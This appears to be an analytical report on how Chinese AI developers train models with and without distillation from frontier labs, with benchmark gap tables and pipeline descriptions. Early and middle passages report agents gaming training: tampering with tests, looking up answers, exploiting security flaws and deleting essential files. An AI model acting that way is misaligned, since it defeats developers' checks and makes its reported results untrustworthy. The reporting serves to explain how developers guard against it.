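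The model cheated by looking up the original fix online, searching the project's history for it, and tampering with the tests. Microsoft blocked most internet access, deleted later versions of the code, and restored the test files before grading. It also used language models to watch for cheating that these measures missed. For other kinds of agent work, such as booking travel or managing stock, Microsoft used language models to generate more than 150 simulated workplaces and 130,000 tasks.

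Microsoft trained separate specialist models for science and contest programming, for agent work, and for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them by fine-tuning a single model on their outputs, and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so for helpfulness Microsoft used judgements from paid human annotators and grades from AI models.

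The claim that MAI-Thinking-1 had no teacher needs some qualification. Bouchard, in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, points out that Microsoft's ban on model-written text covers pretraining, while the later stages include self-distillation and synthetic environments. Neither requires another company's model, but outside models could have helped in smaller ways. Microsoft used an Alibaba model to find near-duplicate documents. It also had models of four strengths attempt each science question to measure its difficulty, and it describes those models by their AIME scores rather than by name. If a rival's model was among them, it influenced which questions MAI-Thinking-1 practised on, but not the reasoning MAI-Thinking-1 imitated.

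### How close MAI-Thinking-1 came to the frontier

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, 94.5% on AIME 2026 and 87.7% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. It scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software engineering, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes this as level with Claude Opus 4.6. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranks below Opus in Anthropic's range.

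Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 about four months before Microsoft published these results. MAI-Thinking-1 was therefore at least four months behind the frontier on SWE-Bench Pro, and further behind if another leading developer had reached that score before Anthropic did. The model did not enter public preview until August, so the lag is two months longer if measured to the date of public access.

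MAI-Thinking-1's overall lag was probably longer, because Microsoft chose the benchmarks and followers tend to look closer to the leaders on public tests than on private ones. A lag of several months still puts it in the same broad range as the best Chinese models, some of whose developers had collected millions of Claude's replies.

Microsoft also compared its base model with those of other followers by measuring how well each one predicted text it had not seen. The usual measure is bits per byte, and lower is better:

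| Base model | Active parameters | Code | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 0.240 | 0.394 | 0.379 |
| Microsoft MAI-Base-1 | 35 billion | 0.244 | 0.398 | 0.384 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 0.248 | 0.404 | 0.385 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 billion | 0.251 | 0.415 | 0.408 |

The comparison somewhat favours Microsoft, because the company used tests from the same collection to choose its training data, and one of those tests consists of Microsoft's own source code. But nothing in the comparison suggests that leaving out model-written text produced a weak base model.

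### How much the web itself teaches

DeepSeek says in its paper on R1 that it pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books without adding synthetic text, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not include these answers on purpose, and accepts that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It also thinks that the worked mathematics and code in the pretraining data helped V3-Base produce the plausible first attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

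This leaked text probably doesn't explain R1-Zero's success. V3-Base's data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so the leaked text came from ordinary chatbots. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 9.3% on AIME 2024, far below R1-Zero's final score. Imitating chatbot answers might have helped R1-Zero get started, but could hardly have taught it to solve problems the chatbots couldn't solve. DeepSeek's smaller experiment on a Qwen model from before the first reasoning models also supports this conclusion.

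MAI-Thinking-1 is a harder case. Its training data includes web pages up to September 2025, PDFs up to December 2025, and books and journals up to March 2026. By then, users could see the full reasoning of R1 and many similar models, and people had posted a lot of it online.

Microsoft AI tried to keep this text out of its training data. It used no open-source training sets and blocked Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models and datasets, along with sites that copy it. It filtered its code for machine-generated files and all its web data for AI-written text. When it used a language model to clean up a page, the model could keep or delete passages but not write new ones.

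These measures are unlikely to have caught every reasoning trace. Even if only one in a million of the 30 trillion pretraining tokens came from traces, that would be 30 million tokens, or roughly 5,600 traces at the average length of R1's fine-tuning examples (about 5,400 tokens). That is about six times the 920 examples that changed how a Qwen model reasoned in an earlier experiment. Traces scattered through pretraining should have much less effect than the same number used for fine-tuning at the end, but nobody has measured how much less.

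GitHub is another likely source of leaks, and code makes up most of Microsoft's training text. Microsoft notes that nearly every public benchmark appears on GitHub many times, often with answers from AI models. Training on this material could raise a model's test scores and also teach it to reason. The 2026 AIME results ease the concern about test scores, since most of Microsoft's data predates that contest, but they can't rule out that the model learned to reason from AI-written answers.

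R1-Zero and MAI-Thinking-1 show that a developer can do without a deliberately collected set of a rival's reasoning traces, but not what would happen if the training data contained no model-written text at all. The narrower finding is the relevant one for an access cut, because followers would keep the web data they had already downloaded.

### The price of going without

Neither developer trained a second full-size model with a teacher, so we can't tell from these two cases how much faster or cheaper that would have been. Microsoft concedes that imitation is a faster way to acquire skills, but argues that a model that learns for itself is more robust and can keep improving for longer. That is plausible but so far more asserted than measured. When DeepSeek compared the two approaches on a 32-billion-parameter model, the version trained with a teacher did much better.

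The final pretraining run for MAI-Thinking-1 was within reach of the stronger Chinese followers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. That puts Microsoft's pretraining and mid-training at about 7 × 10^24 operations and DeepSeek's pretraining of V4-Pro at about 40% more. At the speed Microsoft reached, its 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips would have needed about three weeks.

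The preparation is harder to match. Microsoft trained several thousand small models to choose its data mixture and went through five generations of its design. It also trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, just to compare two mixtures. In reinforcement learning, it generated up to 128 attempts per question, compared with DeepSeek's 16, and needed software that could run across several thousand chips. It describes the gains as log-linear, meaning that each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much training as the last. A follower with few chips could start this process but might have to stop much earlier.

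Microsoft also paid for much of what other followers get from a teacher. It licensed text, bought questions from vendors, and commissioned human judgements from several companies. DeepSeek needed far less for R1-Zero, which had only tens of thousands of questions in each main subject, but the resulting model was also much more limited. A small developer could probably repeat DeepSeek's run on mathematics and contest programming within weeks of losing its teacher. It would need much longer to build hundreds of thousands of working software tasks and to find people to judge everything that a program can't.

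## Followers' own reinforcement-learning and self-improvement pipelines

Several Chinese developers have already built large collections of agent tasks and now use their own models to do most of the building. DeepSeek gives the fullest account in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its September report on a 552-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek used no new algorithm in the later stages of training and attributes essentially all the gains from those stages to more tasks, more varied tasks and better ways of checking them.

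DeepSeek used to use very little compute for post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU hours for V3's post-training out of a total of 2.788 million, less than 0.2%, and part of that work was distilling reasoning skill from DeepSeek's own R1 models. R1 itself took 147,000 GPU hours, equal to about 5% of V3's total. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's reasoning performance, which it reports as on par with GPT-5's, to a larger post-training compute budget, and its better tool use to large-scale task generation.

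### How DeepSeek makes its own tasks

An agent task consists of a problem, an environment (a computer with the right files and tools) and a way to check the result. DeepSeek starts from the real work of employees and outside partners, who use its latest model in their jobs and can choose to send back records and complaints. It then builds imitations of the business software in those records, recreates the situations in which the model failed, and trains the model on them.

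For coding tasks, DeepSeek uses recorded coding sessions, keeping the hard ones, and popular public projects on GitHub. Several agents then divide the work:

1. One agent checks that the project runs and that a program can test it, chooses a starting point, and designs the assignment and its tests.
2. Another installs the software, writes the task description and removes any traces of the solution.
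3. Several different agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector reviews the environment and the attempts, looking for factual errors, tests that don't match the description, and ways to cheat.
5. A repair agent fixes the faults, adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard, and sends the task back for inspection.

DeepSeek also trains the model to build better tasks, rewarding it for ones that are difficult and free of serious flaws. DeepSeek concedes that the model's ability to do this "remains far from perfect". Every time a task appears in a new training run, DeepSeek uses the new attempts to check it again.

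During reinforcement learning, the model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its commands. DeepSeek trained in its own scaffold, in others such as OpenCode, and in several versions of Anthropic's Claude Code. It then merged the parameters of models from different runs to combine their gains, and started the next run from the merged model.

The last step combines specialists. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained more than ten, each with fine-tuning and then GRPO, and used them as teachers for one student. In this version of on-policy distillation, training reduces

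L = Σ_i w_i D_KL(π_student ‖ π_i)

where π_i is specialist i, w_i is its weight, and D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. If the student gives two possible next tokens 50% each and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%, D_KL is 0.51. DeepSeek compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, because looking only at the token the student chose made training less stable. Claude's hidden probabilities rule it out as a teacher here.

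The table shows who could do each step if a follower lost access to frontier models.

| Step | Outside model | Developer's own earlier model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying real work and failures | Not needed | Staff use it and record the results | Needed |
| Building tasks and tests | Helpful | Can do most of it | Needed in expert fields |
| Writing the first worked examples | Helpful | Enough if it sometimes succeeds | Needed if it never does |
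| Attempting the tasks | No use | The model in training must do this | Not needed |
| Grading what a program can't check | Helpful | Can do most of it | Needed in small numbers |
| Merging specialists | Only with access to its probabilities | Does all of it | Not needed |

### Moonshot: from simulated tools to 51 million sandboxes

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on a trillion-parameter model, describes using generated tasks on a large scale. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes, the pipeline writes specifications for tools, creates agents and tasks that call for those tools, and then simulates the agents at work. It might specify a flight-booking tool and ask an agent to rebook a traveller who has missed a connection. A simulator supplies most of the tool's replies because it is fast and cheap to run. For tasks such as coding, Moonshot also runs the agent's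 commands on real software to check whether they work.

*Kimi K2* (Nain, 2025) describes how Moonshot combined rewards from automatic checks with the model's critique of its own answers against written criteria. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot next trained on text and images together and taught the model to split a complex job among several agents working at once.

According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teachers for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three areas (general tasks, agent work and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then distilled them into one model. By Moonshot's count, reported by 许 (2026) in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, it created 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 templates during training and evaluation. A sandbox is an isolated, temporary computer in which an agent can install software and run tests.

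A sandbox can spend up to 98% of its time waiting for the model's next command. Moonshot therefore freezes idle sandboxes to free their memory, and can restore one in as little as 49 milliseconds. DeepSeek needs millions of sandboxes at once and has raised the number it can run on each machine from about 1,000 to more than 2,500. A small follower would struggle to develop such a system, but it can use Moonshot's, which is published under a permissive licence.

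### Z.ai and MiniMax

Agent tasks vary greatly in length, which wastes chips when a training step has to wait for the slowest attempt. If eight machines each run one attempt, and seven finish in ten minutes while the last takes two hours, the machines are busy only about 20% of the time on average. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by starting a new attempt as soon as a machine is free and updating the model as results arrive. But a long attempt may then come from an older version of the model than the one it is used to train.

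Z.ai adopted this approach in *GLM-5* (2026). It had trained agents for the earlier GLM-4.5 through repeated self-distillation, with rewards based on the final outcome. Neither method needs an outside model. Beren lists the bias from training on outdated attempts among the serious engineering problems in reinforcement learning, and access to Claude's answers would not help solve it.

MiniMax has tested how well a model can help with machine-learning engineering. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes three trials in which its M2.7 model worked for 24 hours on 22 machine-learning competitions. The model wrote notes for itself and criticised its own work after each round, and it won more medals as the hours passed. MiniMax also reports that M2.7 debugs its own training scaffold and edits configuration files over hundreds of rounds.

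M2.7 is evidently a useful assistant, but the trials are weaker evidence that it could develop its successor. The competitions need little computing power and provide a score to aim at, whereas developers of a new model have to decide what it should learn and may wait weeks to find out whether they were right.

### Practice without a teacher or a question set

*Absolute Zero* (2025) takes self-improvement further by having one model both set the problems and solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. This also filters out programs that fail to run, are unsafe, or give different outputs from the same input. The program, input and output can then produce three kinds of problem. With the earlier example of a function that merges overlapping meetings, they would be:

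- **Deduction:** given the function and a list of meetings, predict the busy blocks.
- **Abduction:** given the function and the busy blocks, find a list of meetings that would produce them.
- **Induction:** given several lists and their busy blocks, write the function.

The model earns a reward for solving a problem and another for setting a useful one. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for setting the problem is

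r = 1 − s if s > 0, and r = 0 if s = 0

The model gets a reward of 0.75 for a problem solved in two of eight attempts, and nothing for one solved in all eight or in none. This pushes it towards problems it can only just solve, which are also the ones that reinforcement learning can use. As the model improves, old problems bring less reward and it has to find harder ones.

DeepSeek applies the same idea to whole software projects by rewarding its task builder for tasks that are hard but sound. Running a short program is enough to determine its output, but no program can establish that a written assignment is clear, fair and free of loopholes, so DeepSeek has to rely on other agents to check that.

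### Where self-training runs out

When a program can't check the work, developers usually let the model grade itself. DeepSeek gives V4 written criteria and trains its judgement together with its answers, so that better reasoning should also make it a better grader. But if a model rates bad legal arguments highly, it will tend to reward itself for writing them. DeepSeek still collects a few human annotations, which act as a check on this. Still, progress has extended beyond mathematics and code. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists major advances in financial research and 3D modelling, neither of which is easy to grade automatically.

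Cheating gets harder to prevent as the model improves. DeepSeek frequently saw agents look for the answer instead of solving the task, sometimes by exploiting security flaws in the surrounding software. Other agents deleted essential files and crashed their own environments. DeepSeek tightened the restrictions and now treats a crash as a failed attempt. A developer has to keep closing such loopholes, because an exploited test rewards the wrong behaviour thousands of times.

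When tasks are near the limit of a model's ability, a developer also has trouble telling hard ones from broken ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, discards any task that neither a strong Qwen model nor the model in training ever passes. This removes faulty tasks, but also sound ones that are too hard for both models. About 2,000 tasks were left after this and another filter, and training on them still raised the score by 7.8 points on one test of tool use and 9.8 on another. A frontier model would be useful here and would need to produce very few outputs, since a stronger outside model could have shown that some of the discarded tasks were solvable by solving each of them once.

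The other limit is variety, because a model that invents its own tasks tends to stay close to what it already knows. DeepSeek avoids this by using real sessions and public code. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes generating tasks across a standard list of occupations, with tools collected from public directories. Both methods add variety from outside the model without needing another model's answers.

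### Do the big gains come from a model's own attempts?

Beren argues that they do, and that a cut would therefore not hamper Chinese developers much, because they could replace the worked examples with rare successes or paid experts. He adds that American companies also distil, from the human experts they pay, which would make distilling from their models an indirect way to buy expert knowledge.

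There are two main replies. One is that Chinese models improve quickly through reinforcement learning only because distillation first made them good enough for it to work. The other is that reinforcement learning does produce the gains, but its inputs (environments, expert knowledge and reliable graders) are scarce outside the United States. CNAS's point about China's thin market in expert data supports the second reply.

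Experiments with small models support the first step of Beren's argument. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. The trained versions solved more problems than the originals even when both had many attempts, unlike the models Yue and colleagues tested on single-answer problems. The result held for three training algorithms and several model families. However, one of the starting models was a Llama model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs, so the result is equally compatible with the claim that distillation prepares models for reinforcement learning.

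*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) comes closer to a follower's real situation. The researchers further trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code by reinforcement learning alone, on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks. The model improved across six outside benchmarks, and the gain remained significant on those released after the researchers collected the training tasks. One benchmark consisted of software projects lasting several hours, longer than any training task.

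This result supports Beren's view, because a strong follower model improved without any text from a teacher model. It also supports the view that expert tasks are the scarce input, though 1,700 tasks is not many compared with the more than 265,000 software tasks Microsoft built for MAI-Thinking-1. A follower that already has a capable model could probably commission 1,700 domestically, even in a country with few companies that specialise in such work.

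Environments are harder to obtain than coding problems. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gives three reasons: companies limit access to their real systems for security and stability, simulations run by a language model introduce false facts and don't stay consistent with earlier events, and hand-built environments are reliable but expensive. Kuaishou therefore generated environments automatically, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do.

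Some developers use frontier models to create reinforcement-learning tasks. *ProgAgent* (2026) used Google's Gemini to come up with the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 to build the environments. DeepSeek V4 Pro then attempted each task eight times, and the researchers kept the tasks it solved at least once but no more than 80% of the time. After filtering, 215 tasks remained. DeepSeek uses its own models for all three roles, so using Claude in *ProgAgent* looks more convenient than necessary, at least for a developer with a model as good as DeepSeek's.

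The reply about distillation's earlier role is harder to test. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all describe using their own models as teachers, but a pipeline that now runs entirely in-house may have started with skills learned from Claude. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot of collecting Claude's outputs, and Z.ai of distilling the cyber skills of American models. Moonshot has not released K3's training data or reward models. The coding sessions that DeepSeek collects from staff and partners could also include output from another company's model, since DeepSeek doesn't say which model they used.

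That would matter less for the effects of a future cut than it does for assigning credit. Anthropic can't take back what followers' models have already learned, and followers can use each generation of models to train the next. The first reply therefore matters only if the leaders develop a kind of skill that followers' models never show, even in thousands of attempts. In that case there are no rare successes to keep, so Beren's fallback of keeping them doesn't work.

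The second reply seems stronger. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash matches the leaders' models on standard agent benchmarks but still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. One would expect a shortage of experts to cause such a gap, although the model's modest size may also explain it. Beren agrees that environments are a bottleneck but assumes developers will build their own, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do. A follower without thousands of staff using its model, or the machines to run a million sandboxes, would find building them much harder.

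### What followers still import

Even if followers stopped using frontier models' outputs, they would still depend on foreign suppliers, most obviously for chips. Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to pretrain K3. Tencent Technology, in an analysis of *Kimi K3*, infers that Moonshot had the equivalent of several thousand Nvidia Hopper chips but no large systems of the newer GB200 type, which Microsoft used to train MAI-Thinking-1. In its release statement for *Kimi K3*, Moonshot describes its computing power as far from ample and says that design changes yielded 2.5 times as much capability per unit of compute. Its published speed tests used the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

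Z.ai has adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend. That work covers low-level code and the software for serving the model, so it is better evidence that Z.ai can run GLM-5 on Chinese chips than that it can train the next model on them. Sandboxes are less of a problem because they run on ordinary processors. But each sandbox has to wait for an AI chip to generate the agent's next command, so a chip shortage also limits how many attempts a follower can make.

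Some followers buy training data that vendors first made for American companies, according to *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, an AI Proem newsletter article based on off-the-record conversations in Beijing. In its account, a leader pays about $10 million for a set of expert examples and gets one or two months of exclusive use. The vendor can then sell part of the set to companies such as Zhipu or MiniMax for $1–2 million. The article's sources considered buying such data more effective than distillation.

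If that is right, some of the followers' lag is the time it takes for exclusivity to end and a new round of training to finish. Blocking access to Claude would not affect this trade, but a ban on data sales could stop it. A frontier stall might also cut off the supply if the leaders stopped ordering new data. The account is anecdotal, though, and the prices are rough.

AI Proem also relays claims that Moonshot and Zhipu build on DeepSeek's open models, and that much of Chinese progress therefore depends on one company. Moonshot mainly borrowed DeepSeek's designs. K3 uses an attention method from DeepSeek-V2 and a way of distributing work within the model from V3, but Moonshot pretrained K2 itself, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Cutting access to American models would not interrupt this exchange among Chinese developers.

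Followers' pipelines also use American software. DeepSeek trains its model to work inside Claude Code, and IQuest-Q1's developers used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as scaffolds for their own model when building environments. A scaffold is only a program, so a follower can keep the versions it has or switch to an open-source one. Followers also use outside models to measure their progress. Moonshot used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge for one of the benchmarks it reported for *Kimi K3*.

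Followers also use frontier models as coding assistants, which could speed up every part of development without providing any training data. They are starting to replace these assistants with their own models. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. On PostTrain Bench, which tests how well an agent can improve a language model through further training, Moonshot reports 36.6 for K3, compared with 41.4 for Claude Fable 5 and 34.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. An engineer who lost access to Fable 5 and switched to K3 would therefore still have an assistant slightly better at this work than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released seven weeks before K3.

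## What happened when the frontier slowed or its outputs were withheld

Public progress at the frontier has slowed at times, and the leaders have hidden their models' reasoning, banned customers and held back finished models. Throughout these episodes, the leaders kept improving and followers always had access to at least one frontier model. Comparing the gap between leaders and followers before and after each episode still gives some idea of what a full stall or cutoff would do, although chips, methods and the followers were changing too.

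### The slow year after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI gives it 126.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and no other model beat that for nearly a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher in February 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130 that June. The frontier had gained less than 4 points in 15 months, compared with 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

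Chinese developers gained ground quickly. SCSP estimates from a chart of Epoch AI's data that the US lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Scores from a newer version of the index give slightly different numbers, and they show that the gap did not close steadily:

| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap (ECI points) |
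|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2023 | GPT-4 | Baichuan2-13B | 23.6 |
| 24 September 2023 | GPT-4 | Qwen-14B | 13.6 |
| 7 May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | DeepSeek-V2 | 3.0 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | Qwen2.5-72B | 13.6 |
| 20 January 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5.2 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.0 |

SCSP's 9-point figure for November 2025 probably comes from an older version of the index. In Epoch AI's December 2025 scores, Gemini 3 Pro led the best Chinese model by 8.7 points.

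The large gap in September 2023 mostly reflects how late Chinese developers had started. At the start of that month, the largest Chinese model on Epoch AI's list had 13 billion parameters. Later that month, two slightly larger models, InternLM-20B and Alibaba's Qwen-14B, cut the gap by ten points. By May 2024, DeepSeek had a model with 236 billion parameters.

Between 6 September 2023 and 7 May 2024, the best Chinese score rose by 22 points and the frontier score by 1.4. If the leaders had advanced at their later pace of 14 points a year, the gap in May would have been 11 points instead of 3. So the slowdown accounts for about 8 of the 21 points of narrowing, and the followers' own progress accounts for the rest. This estimate assumes that Chinese developers would have improved just as fast behind a faster leader, but they might have improved even faster with better models to learn from and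 copy.

Followers took more than a year to match GPT-4, even though the target was barely moving and OpenAI was selling access to the model for most of that time. Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis has a Chinese model passing it in May 2024, 14 months after its release. On the newer scores, DeepSeek-V2 fell 1.6 points short, and the first Chinese model clearly ahead was Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, after 18 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which is too wide to show which date is right.

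The frontier was also moving more than it seemed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes the slow progress mostly to priorities. OpenAI designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. Meanwhile it was working on reasoning, which outsiders could have guessed from its research on grading each step of a solution and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. A follower that judged by published models that summer would have thought it had almost caught up. Then, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, and the gap went from 5 points to 11 in a day.

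### A gap that opens with each new method

Cloutier and colleagues think that a leader repeatedly jumps ahead by developing a new kind of model, then other developers work out how it was done and close the gap. The researchers divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each, because the old ones become too easy. They set the era's best score on each benchmark to 100 and average the results.

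In the early scaling era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, while Meta's Llama 2, the first open-weight model to come near the frontier, scored 39.9. Llama 3.1 closed that gap in July 2024 with a score of 86, about 17 months after OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the reasoning era, R1 started only 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. For agents, Cloutier and colleagues count from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. They conclude that open-weight models catch up in half the time with each new era.

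Three eras are little evidence for a trend, and this one disappears when models are compared on the ECI. R1 was already ahead of o1-preview on that index in January 2025, after 4.3 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.4 months, so the catch-up time didn't halve. The catch-up time for the early scaling era also depends on which model is chosen as its start. Llama 2 was level with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo within weeks, but no open-weight model passed GPT-4 for 16 months.

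Closing the gap, in this analysis, also means matching the model that opened the era, by which time the leaders have usually released something better. Epoch AI's scores make it possible to calculate the forward-looking lag for later models as well:

| Leader's model | Released | ECI | First Chinese model to score as high | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | Qwen2.5-72B | 18.2 |
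| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |

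Each lag could be off by months, since the scores are uncertain by a few points. Even so, the table fits a cycle better than a halving. DeepSeek matched the first reasoning model in about four months, but followers took six to nine months to match that model's successors. By 2025 the followers knew how to train a reasoning model, but they fell further behind, probably because the leaders were improving theirs with far more compute.

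The cycle doesn't show how followers catch up. Cloutier and colleagues mention both reverse engineering and distillation, and their scores would look the same whichever method followers used.

### o1's hidden reasoning

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and kept the full version private, in part to protect its competitive advantage. Followers therefore couldn't train on o1's reasoning traces, as many developers later did with R1's. Alibaba still released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ-32B on 28 November 2024, 11 weeks after o1-preview. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and showed with R1-Zero that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning, without training on another model's traces.

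Like DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had no access to o1's reasoning, but they were much richer. Google showed an experimental reasoning model in December 2024. The version it released on 21 January 2025, a day after R1, scored 136.2 on the ECI, compared with R1's 139.7, though it belonged to Google's smaller and cheaper Flash line. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February, and it scored 141.8.

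Two of the leaders took three to five and a half months to respond to o1, and DeepSeek took a little over four. That may be how long a capable developer takes to build such a model after someone else has shown it can be done. If so, hiding o1's reasoning did not delay DeepSeek much. All three may also have started before September, since the major developers were publishing research on related methods by mid-2024.

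This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, in which hiding the full reasoning lowered a student model's score on a coding test by nearly nine points. But those students learned only by imitation, and a follower can recover some of the loss with its own reinforcement learning. OpenAI also kept selling o1's answers, and by November the researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University were using them as training data.

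R1 was also further behind than it looked. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. If the December version was as good as the released one, OpenAI's best model was 7 points ahead of R1 in January, not 3.

### Bans on use from China

OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own ban to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms anywhere in the world. If access to these models were the main thing keeping followers close, they should have fallen further behind after each ban.

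After OpenAI's ban, the gap widened from about 5 points in July to 13.6 in December, then narrowed to 3 in January. The release of o1 explains the increase and the release of R1 explains the decrease, so any effect of the ban was too small to see. Followers could also still use Claude, or reach OpenAI's models through resellers.

After Anthropic's ban, the gap grew from about 5 points in September 2025 to 8.6 in December and 10.3 in March 2026. But the ban did not stop Chinese developers from using Claude. By far the largest campaign on record, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, ran from May to July 2026, while the gap was shrinking.

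These scores give little sign that Alibaba's campaign helped the followers catch up, although the timing fits. Alibaba's best score rose by 2.9 points between 19 May and 2 August, a rate of 14 points a year, which is no faster than the frontier's usual pace. Moonshot's best score rose more, by 6.3 points between April and July, but Moonshot had moved to a much larger base model in that time. The campaign may still help Alibaba's later models, since text collected in July can hardly have shaped a model released at the start of August.

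scaling01 tried to work out when large-scale distillation began by looking for unusually fast progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese developers have improved faster than the American ones since some time between August and October 2025, which is when Anthropic tightened its ban. He doesn't put much weight on this himself. The speed-up doesn't appear on the ECI, and it could also come from training for popular benchmarks, or from his having picked the two fastest-growing Chinese developers.

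### Mythos Preview, a teacher few could use

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. An estimate by scaling01 puts the model at 161 ECI points (90% interval 158 to 166), above any model on sale at the time. Followers therefore could not use its outputs to train their own models.

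OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, on 23 April, so followers spent only 16 days without a model on the market that roughly matched Mythos Preview's general ability. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, on general sale on 9 June, 63 days after Mythos Preview. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model that Anthropic distilled from Mythos Preview and gave extra safety training.

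Three days after Fable 5's release, US export controls took Anthropic's newest models offline for all non-American users, according to *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026). The controls lasted until 30 June. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it could have used Fable 5 as a teacher model for at most 19 days, and K3 must have been nearly finished for some of that time.

Meanwhile, followers could still use Anthropic's older models. The first Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described ran from 22 April to 5 June, while Mythos Preview was restricted and Fable 5 was not yet on sale. The strongest Claude model on general sale was Opus 4.7 (155.9 points) until 28 May, and then Opus 4.8 (157.7 points). Withholding Mythos Preview left followers with a Claude teacher 3 to 5 points weaker. The small experiments suggest that a difference of that size matters little unless the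 stronger teacher has a different kind of skill, which in this case was mainly hacking.

Kimi K3 scored 157.3 points, almost exactly level with Opus 4.8. This fits Kevin Xu's assumption in Interconnected that a student model can only rise to the level of its teacher, but one match is too little evidence to establish it. Stronger OpenAI models were on sale at the same time, and a developer that used no teacher could have reached the same score.

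### Whether a Chinese model has reached Mythos Preview's level

In July 2026 scaling01 projected that, if the Chinese developer Moonshot kept to its own trend, it would reach 161 points on 23 December, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview (90% range 7.1 to 10.6 months). Z.ai, also Chinese, was projected to get there on 31 December, after 8.8 months (6.6 to 12.5). Z.ai's founder was more confident. *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports that he told Elon Musk in June that China would match Anthropic's top model before the end of the year.

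No Chinese model had done so on the ECI by mid-August. Kimi K3 came closest, but even the top of its 90% interval, 159.7, is below the estimate for Mythos Preview.

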